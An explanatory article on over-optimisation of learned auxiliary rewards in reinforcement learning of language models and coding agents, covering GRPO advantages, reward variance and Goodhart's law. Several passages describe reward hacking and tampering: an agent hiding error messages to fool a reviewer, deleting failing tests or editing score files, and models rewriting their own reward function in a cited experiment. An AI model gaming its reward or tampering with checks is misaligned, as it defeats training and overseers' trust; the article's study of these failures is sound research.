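# Over-optimising a learned auxiliary signal: when the helper reward is easier to raise than the real objective

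## What a grounded objective and a learned auxiliary signal are

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score that developers care about is often rare, late or expensive. For example, whether a program passes its tests may be known only once it is finished. Developers therefore add a second score from a model that has learned from data to estimate how well things are going. This helper score often speeds up training, but training can also raise it without improving the real result. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that keeps raising the helper score after the real result has stopped improving.

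### How the training works

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. An agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and finds itself in a new situation. One full run of the loop is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training aims to increase the return rather than the immediate reward because actions have delayed consequences. For example, a drone that provides wireless coverage gets the most immediate reward by hovering over the densest crowd, but if its battery is low, staying there may end the mission, and leaving to recharge can bring a higher return.

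A language model fits the same scheme. The model is the policy, its situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A finished response is an episode.

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive these methods from a single objective, J, the average return over the episodes that the current policy produces. Nobody can list every possible episode, so the training program samples some and relies on an identity:

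∇J = average of [ R × ∇ log p ]

R is the return of a sampled episode, p is the probability of that episode under the policy, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters has the largest effect. For each sampled episode, the update takes the parameter change that would make the episode more likely and scales it by the episode's return.

In this form the update is noisy. If every return lies between 90 and 100, every sample gets a strong push upward, which makes the difference between 90 and 100 hard to detect. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, roughly the average return, from each return, so that samples above it become more likely and samples below it less likely. This leaves the expected update unchanged. Probabilities always add up to one, so pushing every action by the same amount cancels out on average.

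In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, the baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return from a half-finished output. The critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory and computing bill. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The program samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with the rest of its group:

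advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at one bug. Two succeed and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a small language model that was trained to explain access-control decisions but rewarded only for the decisions. The model already got the decisions right, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal.

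### A coding agent and its reviewer

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix bugs. An episode is one attempt at one bug, perhaps forty steps long, in which the agent opens files, searches, edits and runs commands. The full test suite takes an hour, so it runs only once, after the last step. Early in training, nineteen attempts in twenty fail. At that rate, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the hours spent testing them are wasted.

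The company therefore builds a reviewer by training a model on old attempts with known test results. At each step of an attempt, the reviewer predicts whether the attempt will pass and returns a score between 0 and 1 within a second. Eight failed attempts now have eight different scores, and the policy can learn from the differences.

Passing the full test suite is the grounded objective, the result the training is for, and it is measured by something the reviewer does not control. A reward for that result alone is an outcome reward, and because it comes only at the end, the return is a delayed return. The reviewer's score is an auxiliary signal, an extra score meant to help the policy learn the grounded objective. A learned model that scores intermediate steps is called a process critic or, in work on language models, a process reward model (PRM). *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes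 several such models for coding agents, which supplement the tests with feedback along the way. Adding an extra reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. One form of it provably leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, but adding a reviewer's raw score has no such guarantee.

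### How grounded is a test suite?

The tests are only partly grounded, because the company wants working software and a test suite checks only some of what working software does. We can judge how grounded any measure is by asking who or what could change the score without changing the result. Many things could do this to the reviewer's score, including a confident comment, a tidier variable name, an extra check that does nothing, or retraining on new data. Fewer things could do it to the test score, but some still could.

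Tests that check too little let incorrect code pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. When the auditors ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, 68 of the patches failed. Other tests are so strict that they reject correct code. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires the exact error message of the original fix, so an equally correct fix with different wording fails. Errors can also come from the program that reads the test log. In another audit that *Patch correctness in automated program repair* covers, repairs to the log reader alone changed the verdict on 79 patches from SWE-bench Verified.

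Both faults are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Human reviewers judged the problem to be low test coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without telling them the source. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for noise in their judgement. That correction was large, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. The figure of about half overstates how often passing code is wrong, because some rejections concerned style rather than whether the patch fixed the bug, and the agents,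 all from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), however, concluded that passing the tests is a reliable sign of correctness on the benchmarks it used, after experienced Python programmers checked 100 patches that had passed. How far a pass can be trusted depends on the test suite, and some of these tests came from programming contests, whose organisers write tests specifically to catch wrong solutions.

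Groundedness is a matter of degree. In the running example, the reviewer is the least grounded measure. The test suite is more grounded, a maintainer's decision is more grounded still, and a year of trouble-free use is near the top of the scale. A measure can also become less grounded over time. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues from work on coding agents that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy grows more capable. A stronger agent may find other ways to pass a test suite that a weak agent can pass only by fixing the bug.

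### Three jobs for a learned scorer

How much harm the reviewer's mistakes do depends on how its scores are used. They do the least harm in ranking, where the agent writes 32 complete attempts, the reviewer scores them, and the company keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so a mistake leads to only one bad pick. However, a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt that the reviewer scores far too high. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a reviewer of this kind, which scores whole attempts instead of single steps. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could pick worse attempts as the number of candidates grew.

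A scorer can also serve as the baseline, as the critic does in PPO. The tests still supply the reward, and the scorer only estimates the expected reward, which is subtracted from it. A poor baseline makes training slower and less stable but does not change its goal. However, many systems also use the critic's predictions in place of rewards that have not arrived yet, and Shen and colleagues note that the critic's errors then bias the update.

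In the third job, the scorer's output is all or part of the reward. Each update shifts the policy slightly towards outputs the scorer rates highly, including those it overrates, because training treats a mistakenly high score as success. These shifts accumulate over thousands of updates.

How well a scorer ranks attempts is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved the choice among finished attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each was used as the reward, training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The scorer that led to collapse was worse at telling good attempts from bad across the whole range, and its scores matched real success rates about a third as well. The ranking test didn't reveal this because it checks only whether the top pick is right, while a reward must also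 score mediocre and nearly correct attempts accurately.

Shum and colleagues then trained the same model on different rewards, using their final, better reviewer. With the reviewer's score alone, the model improved faster at first but gave weaker results later. With tests alone, it improved slowly at first and levelled off early. It did best when trained on both, solving 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified against 51.8% with tests alone, so a learned signal can be worth having. However, the reviewer was trained on attempts that tests had labelled. Where those tests are wrong, the reviewer is likely to be wrong in the same way, and comparing it with the tests will not reveal the error.

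### When the two scores part

In over-optimisation, the proxy (the score that training raises in place of the real goal) and the grounded objective typically rise together at first. Then the grounded objective stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the running example, with made-up numbers, the average reviewer score might go from 0.50 to 0.70 to 0.90 while the share of bugs fixed goes from 20% to 35% and then down to 28%.

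Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models and tied it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score throughout. That score rose and then fell, both under reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of many samples. The "true" score was itself a model's output, so the curve shows how the smaller models' scores diverged from the large model's, but not how well the large model matched human raters.

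Definitions of over-optimisation differ on whether it includes a stall, in which the proxy keeps rising but the true reward levels off. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it strictly, as the regime in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward, though the paper also describes performance that levels off. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise identifies it by rising reward and falling correctness. The broader definition, which includes stalls, is more useful to a developer, because a run that spends computing time raising the proxy without improving the true reward has already failed. But a stall is harder to diagnose, because the policy may have reached the limit of its ability, and only a comparison run with a better reward can show whether it has. A constant gap between the two scores isn't evidence of over-optimisation,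 since a reviewer that overrates every output by the same amount still favours the better ones.

### Neighbouring failures

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as closely related names for one weakness. That grouping is reasonable for a survey but too coarse for repairing a training run, because the fault is in a different place in each case.

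In reward tampering, the system interferes with the measurement. For example, the coding agent deletes a failing test or edits the file that stores the reviewer's scores. In over-optimisation, the reviewer runs as its builders intended but gives poor work a high score, so locking down files prevents only tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses tampering in a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under 1% of trials, and the training sequence was artificial.

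Goal misgeneralisation can arise with a perfect reward. Suppose that in every training task, the bug report names the file that contains the fault. An agent that has learned to edit the named file and an agent that has learned to find the fault will receive the same, correct rewards. Their behaviour differs only later, when a report names the wrong file. By contrast, anyone who measures the grounded objective can see over-optimisation during training, because the reward is wrong on the training tasks.

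The most similar problem is a loophole in a hand-written reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides these loopholes into flawed scoring rules and environments with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. Arunkumar and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a flawed rule, because they could compute the true score exactly. Their model had to name the factors behind an access-control decision, and one of their scoring rules checked only whether the named factors were enough to determine the decision. Naming nearly every factor always satisfies that rule. The model began naming about eight factors when three were enough, and its score under the rule reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Runs on the exact reward averaged 0.871, so the drop was not due to a lack of ability.

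The curve is the same as with a learned scorer, but the rule is much easier to fix. Anyone who reads it can see that it lacks a penalty for irrelevant factors, and can add one. A learned reviewer has no single line to edit because its mistakes are spread over millions or billions of parameters, and they appear only on inputs that somebody, or the policy in training, happens to try.

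## Why one signal is easier to optimise than another

Training may raise the reviewer's score much faster than the share of bugs fixed, for reasons that depend on the agent as well as the two scores. An agent learns nothing from tests it never passes, but it can learn a lot from the same tests if it passes them half the time. A signal is easy for a given policy to optimise when the policy's current outputs get clearly different scores and some change within its reach would raise those scores.

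### When every attempt fails

Suppose the coding agent fixes 1% of bugs and the training program samples 16 attempts per bug. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains no success as (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. Here that is 0.99^16, so about 85% of groups contain no success and get no gradient from the tests, which is the cold-start problem. Most of the other groups contain a single success, which gets an advantage of +3.87, while each failure gets −0.26.

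*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when successes are rare, the chance of a usable group is roughly G × p. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups are therefore empty. Larger groups help, but at a 1% success rate the company would need 69 attempts per bug, each requiring an hour of testing, for an even chance of at least one success.

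In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to draw solutions to puzzles, sampling 16 videos per puzzle. In one experiment, they gave a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything else. The model's success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths that fill a grid, it went only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Their main training run gave partial credit for features such as connected paths and filled squares, and it reached 7.9% on FlowFree. It reached 72.2% on mazes, so partial credit brought no visible benefit there.

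Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure on FlowFree to the cold start, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. If every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups would have contained at least one success. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, which would have left most groups with none.

Outcome rewards can also stop providing a training signal late in training, when every attempt in a group succeeds. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of groups with no advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while the language model Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time.

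### How a tiny weight can set the whole update

The obvious fix is to add the reviewer's score with a small weight, λ, so that the tests still dominate:

reward = test result + λ × reviewer score

In a group where every attempt fails, the test result is the same constant for all of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. What remains is λ times each attempt's distance from the mean reviewer score. The group's standard deviation is also λ times that of the reviewer scores, so

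advantage = λ(a − ā) ÷ λs = (a − ā) ÷ s

where a is the attempt's reviewer score, ā is the group's mean reviewer score and s is the standard deviation of those scores. The weight has cancelled. If four failed attempts have reviewer scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whether λ is 1 or 0.001.

The weight matters again once a group contains both passes and failures. With one success in sixteen, the test results have a standard deviation of 0.24, while a reviewer with a spread of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.001. The test results therefore determine the update in about 15% of groups, and the reviewer's scores alone determine it in the other 85%.

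This calculation for failed attempts is an illustration, but Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, published the same algebra for groups whose answers all agree. They trained a small model on 30 competition mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. An answer earned the main reward if it matched the most common answer among eight attempts. Matching answers also received a small bonus or penalty based on the pattern of confidence in their reasoning. When all eight attempts agreed, only this bonus or penalty determined the update, and its weight approximately cancelled out.

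The cancellation is only approximate because training programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With Gwak and Ritter's constant of one millionth and a reviewer spread of 0.1, λ would have to fall to about 0.00001 before the advantages halved. They caution that the size of the advantages does not directly determine how far the parameters move. Random errors in a reviewer would partly cancel across groups, but a consistent preference, such as one for longer comments, would push in the same direction in every group.

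A bonus that takes over training can still be useful. Gwak and Ritter's best bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same method without it. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) got mixed results from bonuses when they trained one model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Every task had a bonus for short answers, and writing also had one from a learned reward model. Removing all the bonuses raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3.

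Leng and colleagues used *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately before adding them up. This preserves the weights but erases the size of the raw differences. In their worked example, eight answers are all correct, and one of them has a bonus 0.01 lower than the rest. Its combined score is −2.47, lower than the −1.87 that a wrong answer gets in a group that is half right. Their reward design prevents the bonus from dominating among failed mathematics answers by giving wrong answers no bonus, but the same rule would remove the only signal available to a policy in a cold start.

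Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant of GRPO that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses. A small λ then produces small advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when the reward came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. The reviewer would still be the only thing that ranks failed attempts, but its mistakes would move the policy less.

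### Reward variance

The gaps between scores also limit how fast a policy can learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how widely the model spreads the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

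reward variance = average of [ (r − r̄)² ]

Here r is the score of an output sampled from the policy, and r̄ is the average score of such outputs. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, variance depends on the gaps between them and on what the policy tends to write. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

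They proved that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance taken at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the proxy. It arises because low variance makes the gradient small, and also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.01 at 1%. The cold start is thus a case of low reward variance.

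A perfectly accurate reward can therefore be slow to learn from. Suppose the agent is equally likely to make each of three attempts. From worst to best, one reviewer scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. The second reviewer's scores have about 430 times the variance, so the minimum time is about 7.6 times longer with the accurate reviewer.

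Razin and colleagues proved that this disadvantage has no upper limit. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model in the proof still scores a very good output much higher than everything else, and its errors are in how it orders the rest. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible output.

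The bound describes training on the raw reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, amplifies small reward differences and may remove some of the delay, but it also amplifies noise. It doesn't help if the high-scoring outputs are so rare that the policy never samples one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on several rewards, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements and built a sixth that ranked outputs exactly as it did but gave them scores that were closer together. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The true reward rose much more slowly when Pythia was trained on the sixth model than when it was trained on less accurate ones.

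Early in training, optimising a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than optimising the true reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when training on learned rewards, and sometimes fell. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with this gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate but slow to optimise, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Similar patterns appeared in experiments with policies of up to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion.

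The same limit appears in another training method, in which developers train a policy to imitate its successful attempts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that the improvement depends on how much the chance of success varies across the policy's own actions. If a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Russo also shows that replacing the success criterion with a proxy can make the improvement larger, but the policy may then improve at the wrong thing.

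### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A reward model's accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings barely affect training and others speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

Two kinds of reward-model error are benign. If the model gives an output a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, training usually makes that output less likely anyway. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect, because each output's contribution to the update is proportional to its probability. This holds only for a limited time, since the policy may later drift towards outputs that were once improbable.

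The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. Shang and colleagues identify another, giving a bad but common output a middling score. That score is too low for the policy to favour the bad output in the end, but it can delay learning for a long time. A low score for a mediocre output can therefore help, because it stops the policy from settling on that output.

The theorem behind this applies to a simplified policy whose outputs share no features. Training then raises an output's internal score, from which the policy computes its probability, at the rate

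probability × advantage

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but the mediocre one is so much more common that its score grows about 18 times faster. Soon the policy produces the mediocre output nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best output is even rarer, and its advantage has shrunk to about 0.2.

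Shang and colleagues proved that the delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability falls. For a starting probability of one in a million, their bounds imply a minimum slowdown of only about threefold, ignoring constant factors, though the true figure may be larger. The delay also depends on the mediocre and best outputs being unrelated, because learning the mediocre one can help with the best one if they have enough in common.

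Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave partial credit, with half a point for each instruction, and the other was all-or-nothing, with a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. However, in some cases where the difficulty was unequal, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

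These results are consistent with the FlowFree experiment, where partial credit helped. An all-or-nothing reward works only if the policy sometimes succeeds completely. If it almost never does, partial credit may be the only way to start learning, even though it risks stalling training later.

Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors unlikely to do harm. They tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still cannot reliably tell from a score on a fixed dataset which reward model will train a given policy well.

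### Late rewards and rare rewards

The usual argument for scoring each step is that the real result comes late, so it does not show which of the policy's forty steps mattered. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish late reward, which they call temporal sparsity, from spatial sparsity, where few actions earn any reward. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses a series of movements and gets most of its reward at the end, if it finishes close to a target.

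Adding time steps only added a later phase in which the agent learned a straighter, more efficient path; the agent took no longer to learn to reach the target. Rarity hindered learning far more, because the learning signal fades exponentially with the square of the distance by which the agent misses. Doubling the miss from two effective target widths to four makes the push towards the target about 200 times weaker.

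The model leaves out much of what makes late rewards hard in practice. It follows the average update, so it has no sampling noise, but reducing noise is one of the main reasons to score individual steps. It also gives each time step its own parameters. Vastola and Rajan set up the starting policy so that its final position varies by the same amount however many steps it takes, but in many real tasks, extra steps make success rarer. A coding agent that has to get forty steps right succeeds about 45% of the time if it has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and about 1.5% of the time if that chance is 90%.

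The result still weakens the argument from delay alone. If the coding agent already passed the tests half the time, most groups would contain both passes and failures, and the policy could learn from them even though the test results came last. A process critic is most valuable when it helps the agent find successes it would otherwise almost never reach. Other methods can do this too. In Vastola and Rajan's model, matching the amount of exploration to the remaining distance made learning time grow with the cube of the initial miss instead of exponentially. Starting the coding agent on easier bugs might work similarly, without adding a second score it could exploit.

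### When an easy signal does harm

An auxiliary signal does harm only when it is easy to optimise and also has an error that the policy can reach during training. If the outputs that score well are also good, an easy signal speeds up learning.

Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried, and training raised its score the most. But because it was inaccurate, it did not produce a larger gain in true reward than the other models. They also found that reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking, since the policy learns from the scores of its own outputs.

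A reward can be over-optimised even when it does not come from a learned model. In a small experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the prompt asked the model to solve school mathematics problems and put the final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags. The share of outputs with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 0.968 in 20 steps and later reached 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the output, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in the same 20 steps and ended at 0.025. The rule measured formatting correctly, but it gave right and wrong answers the same reward if they were between tags, and the policy could already produce tagged wrong answers at the start of training.

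A second run rewarded any output that contained the correct number. That reward rose only from 0.377 to 0.498 in 100 steps, while the use of tags, which this run did not reward, fell from 0.390 to 0.062. The rewards in the two runs started at similar levels, so reward variance probably does not explain the whole difference in speed, although the variance within each problem may still have differed. A likelier reason is that adding the tags works on every problem, while the correct arithmetic differs from problem to problem.

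A third run gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and formatting 0.3. The use of tags rose from 0.390 to 0.838, and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Formatting was still easier to learn than correctness, but accuracy did not collapse once the reward also depended on the answer. Each reward was tried with only one random seed, so the exact figures may not repeat.

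## How optimising an imperfect signal goes wrong

The harm a reachable error does depends on the kind of error. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The adage now known as Goodhart's law is a later paraphrase. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this breakdown, which often occur together.

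### Goodhart's four kinds

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The reviewer's score is an attempt's true quality plus some error, so the attempts with the highest scores tend to have both good quality and errors in their favour. If the company keeps the best-scoring of 32 attempts, the score will usually overstate how good that attempt is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

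In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Suppose the reviewer learned from old attempts with up to five extra checks, and those with more checks passed the tests more often. The reviewer may then give a very high score to an attempt with fifty checks, although it has no data on whether that many help. The relationship it learned may have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in the ordinary range. Or the actual relationship between checks and passing may change beyond some point, for example where the checks use up steps that the agent needs to fix the bug.

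Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation raises a sign of success that does not cause success. Unlike the fifty checks, the sign can be something ordinary, such as a clear summary of the change. Careful attempts may both fix the bug and end with such a summary, so it helps the reviewer to predict which old attempts passed. Once training makes the agent write a clear summary every time, the summary no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, and writing it does not fix the bug.

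Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. A coding agent would do something similar if it worked out what the reviewer rewards and wrote its attempts to match. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is broad and can include any agent that responds to an incentive by exploiting a gap in the metric. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that can.

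### Noise alone: disappointing but still rising

Suppose the true value of an attempt, U, follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reviewer's score is U plus an independent error, X, with the same distribution. For an attempt with a score of 3, a formula that Gao and colleagues give reduces to

expected U = score × Var(U) ÷ (Var(U) + Var(X)) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5

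On average, half of the high score is quality and half is luck. If the company picks the best-scoring of 100 attempts, the winner's score averages about 3.5 and its quality about 1.8. With 1,000 attempts, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens, but quality keeps rising because it accounts for half of the increase in score.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law, because the shortfall is just the error that any imperfect measure leaves, whereas the law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed.

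*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the correction is to halve every score. This makes the company's expectations accurate but doesn't change which attempts it chooses, because every attempt keeps its rank. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, because an unreliable 3 may then be worth less than a reliable 2.

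### Random and systematic errors

Noise does less harm in training than in a single choice, provided each scoring has a new random error. Suppose a reviewer returns only pass (1) or fail (0), and gives the wrong verdict at random 30% of the time. A correct attempt earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3. Training still favours correct attempts, but learning is slower because the gap is 0.4 instead of 1.

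Now suppose a second reviewer is right about 90% of old attempts, and its only mistake is to pass every attempt that hides the error message without fixing the fault. A policy that learns to hide error messages will get a perfect score and fix no bugs. This reviewer is more accurate on the old attempts than the one with random errors, but it is a much worse reward because the policy can learn the pattern in its errors.

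The same contrast appeared in an experiment with monitors, which are models that check a policy's outputs for cheating during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as learned monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

### Why the true value stops rising

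Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise, independent of the true score, cannot make the true score fall while the proxy keeps rising. The true score did fall in their results, so some other kind of error must have been present.

Optimisation can go wrong when the signal has rare, large errors. Suppose the normal distributions are the same as before, but one attempt in a thousand triggers a flaw in the reviewer that adds 10 to its score, whatever its quality. Among attempts that score above 3, ordinary ones outnumber those that trigger the flaw by about 17 to 1, and the average true value is about 1.7. Among attempts that score above 6, those that trigger the flaw outnumber ordinary ones by about 90 to 1, and the average true value falls to 0.04.

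In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result that depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so large errors become rare much faster.

If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit, as long as the true value has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and much heavier than the true value's, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average of unselected attempts. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

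Limiting how far training moves the policy does not solve this. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its attempts raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL cost of about 0.08. If it produces errors above a million in one attempt in 100,000, it gains at least 10 again, and the KL cost is only about 0.00015. In both cases nearly all attempts are as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach any score you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

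This failure, caused by heavy-tailed errors, seems unlikely in current systems. A reviewer that scores between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents the problem. They also tested two public reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous.

A search for high-scoring inputs also found none that would let a policy gain much reward at low KL divergence. If a policy used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These tests measured rewards, not their errors, so they suggest but don't prove that the error is light-tailed. Even if the error is heavy-tailed, training might not find the low-KL policies that the proof describes.

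Error that is independent of the true value also cannot explain why a policy ends up worse than it started. Whatever the error's distribution, a better attempt is at least as likely as a worse one to reach a given score, so selecting for high scores cannot reduce average quality below its starting level. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent.

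Optimising a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward even when the proxy has no noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where it can do more of one thing only by doing less of another. Training then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which can lower the true reward.

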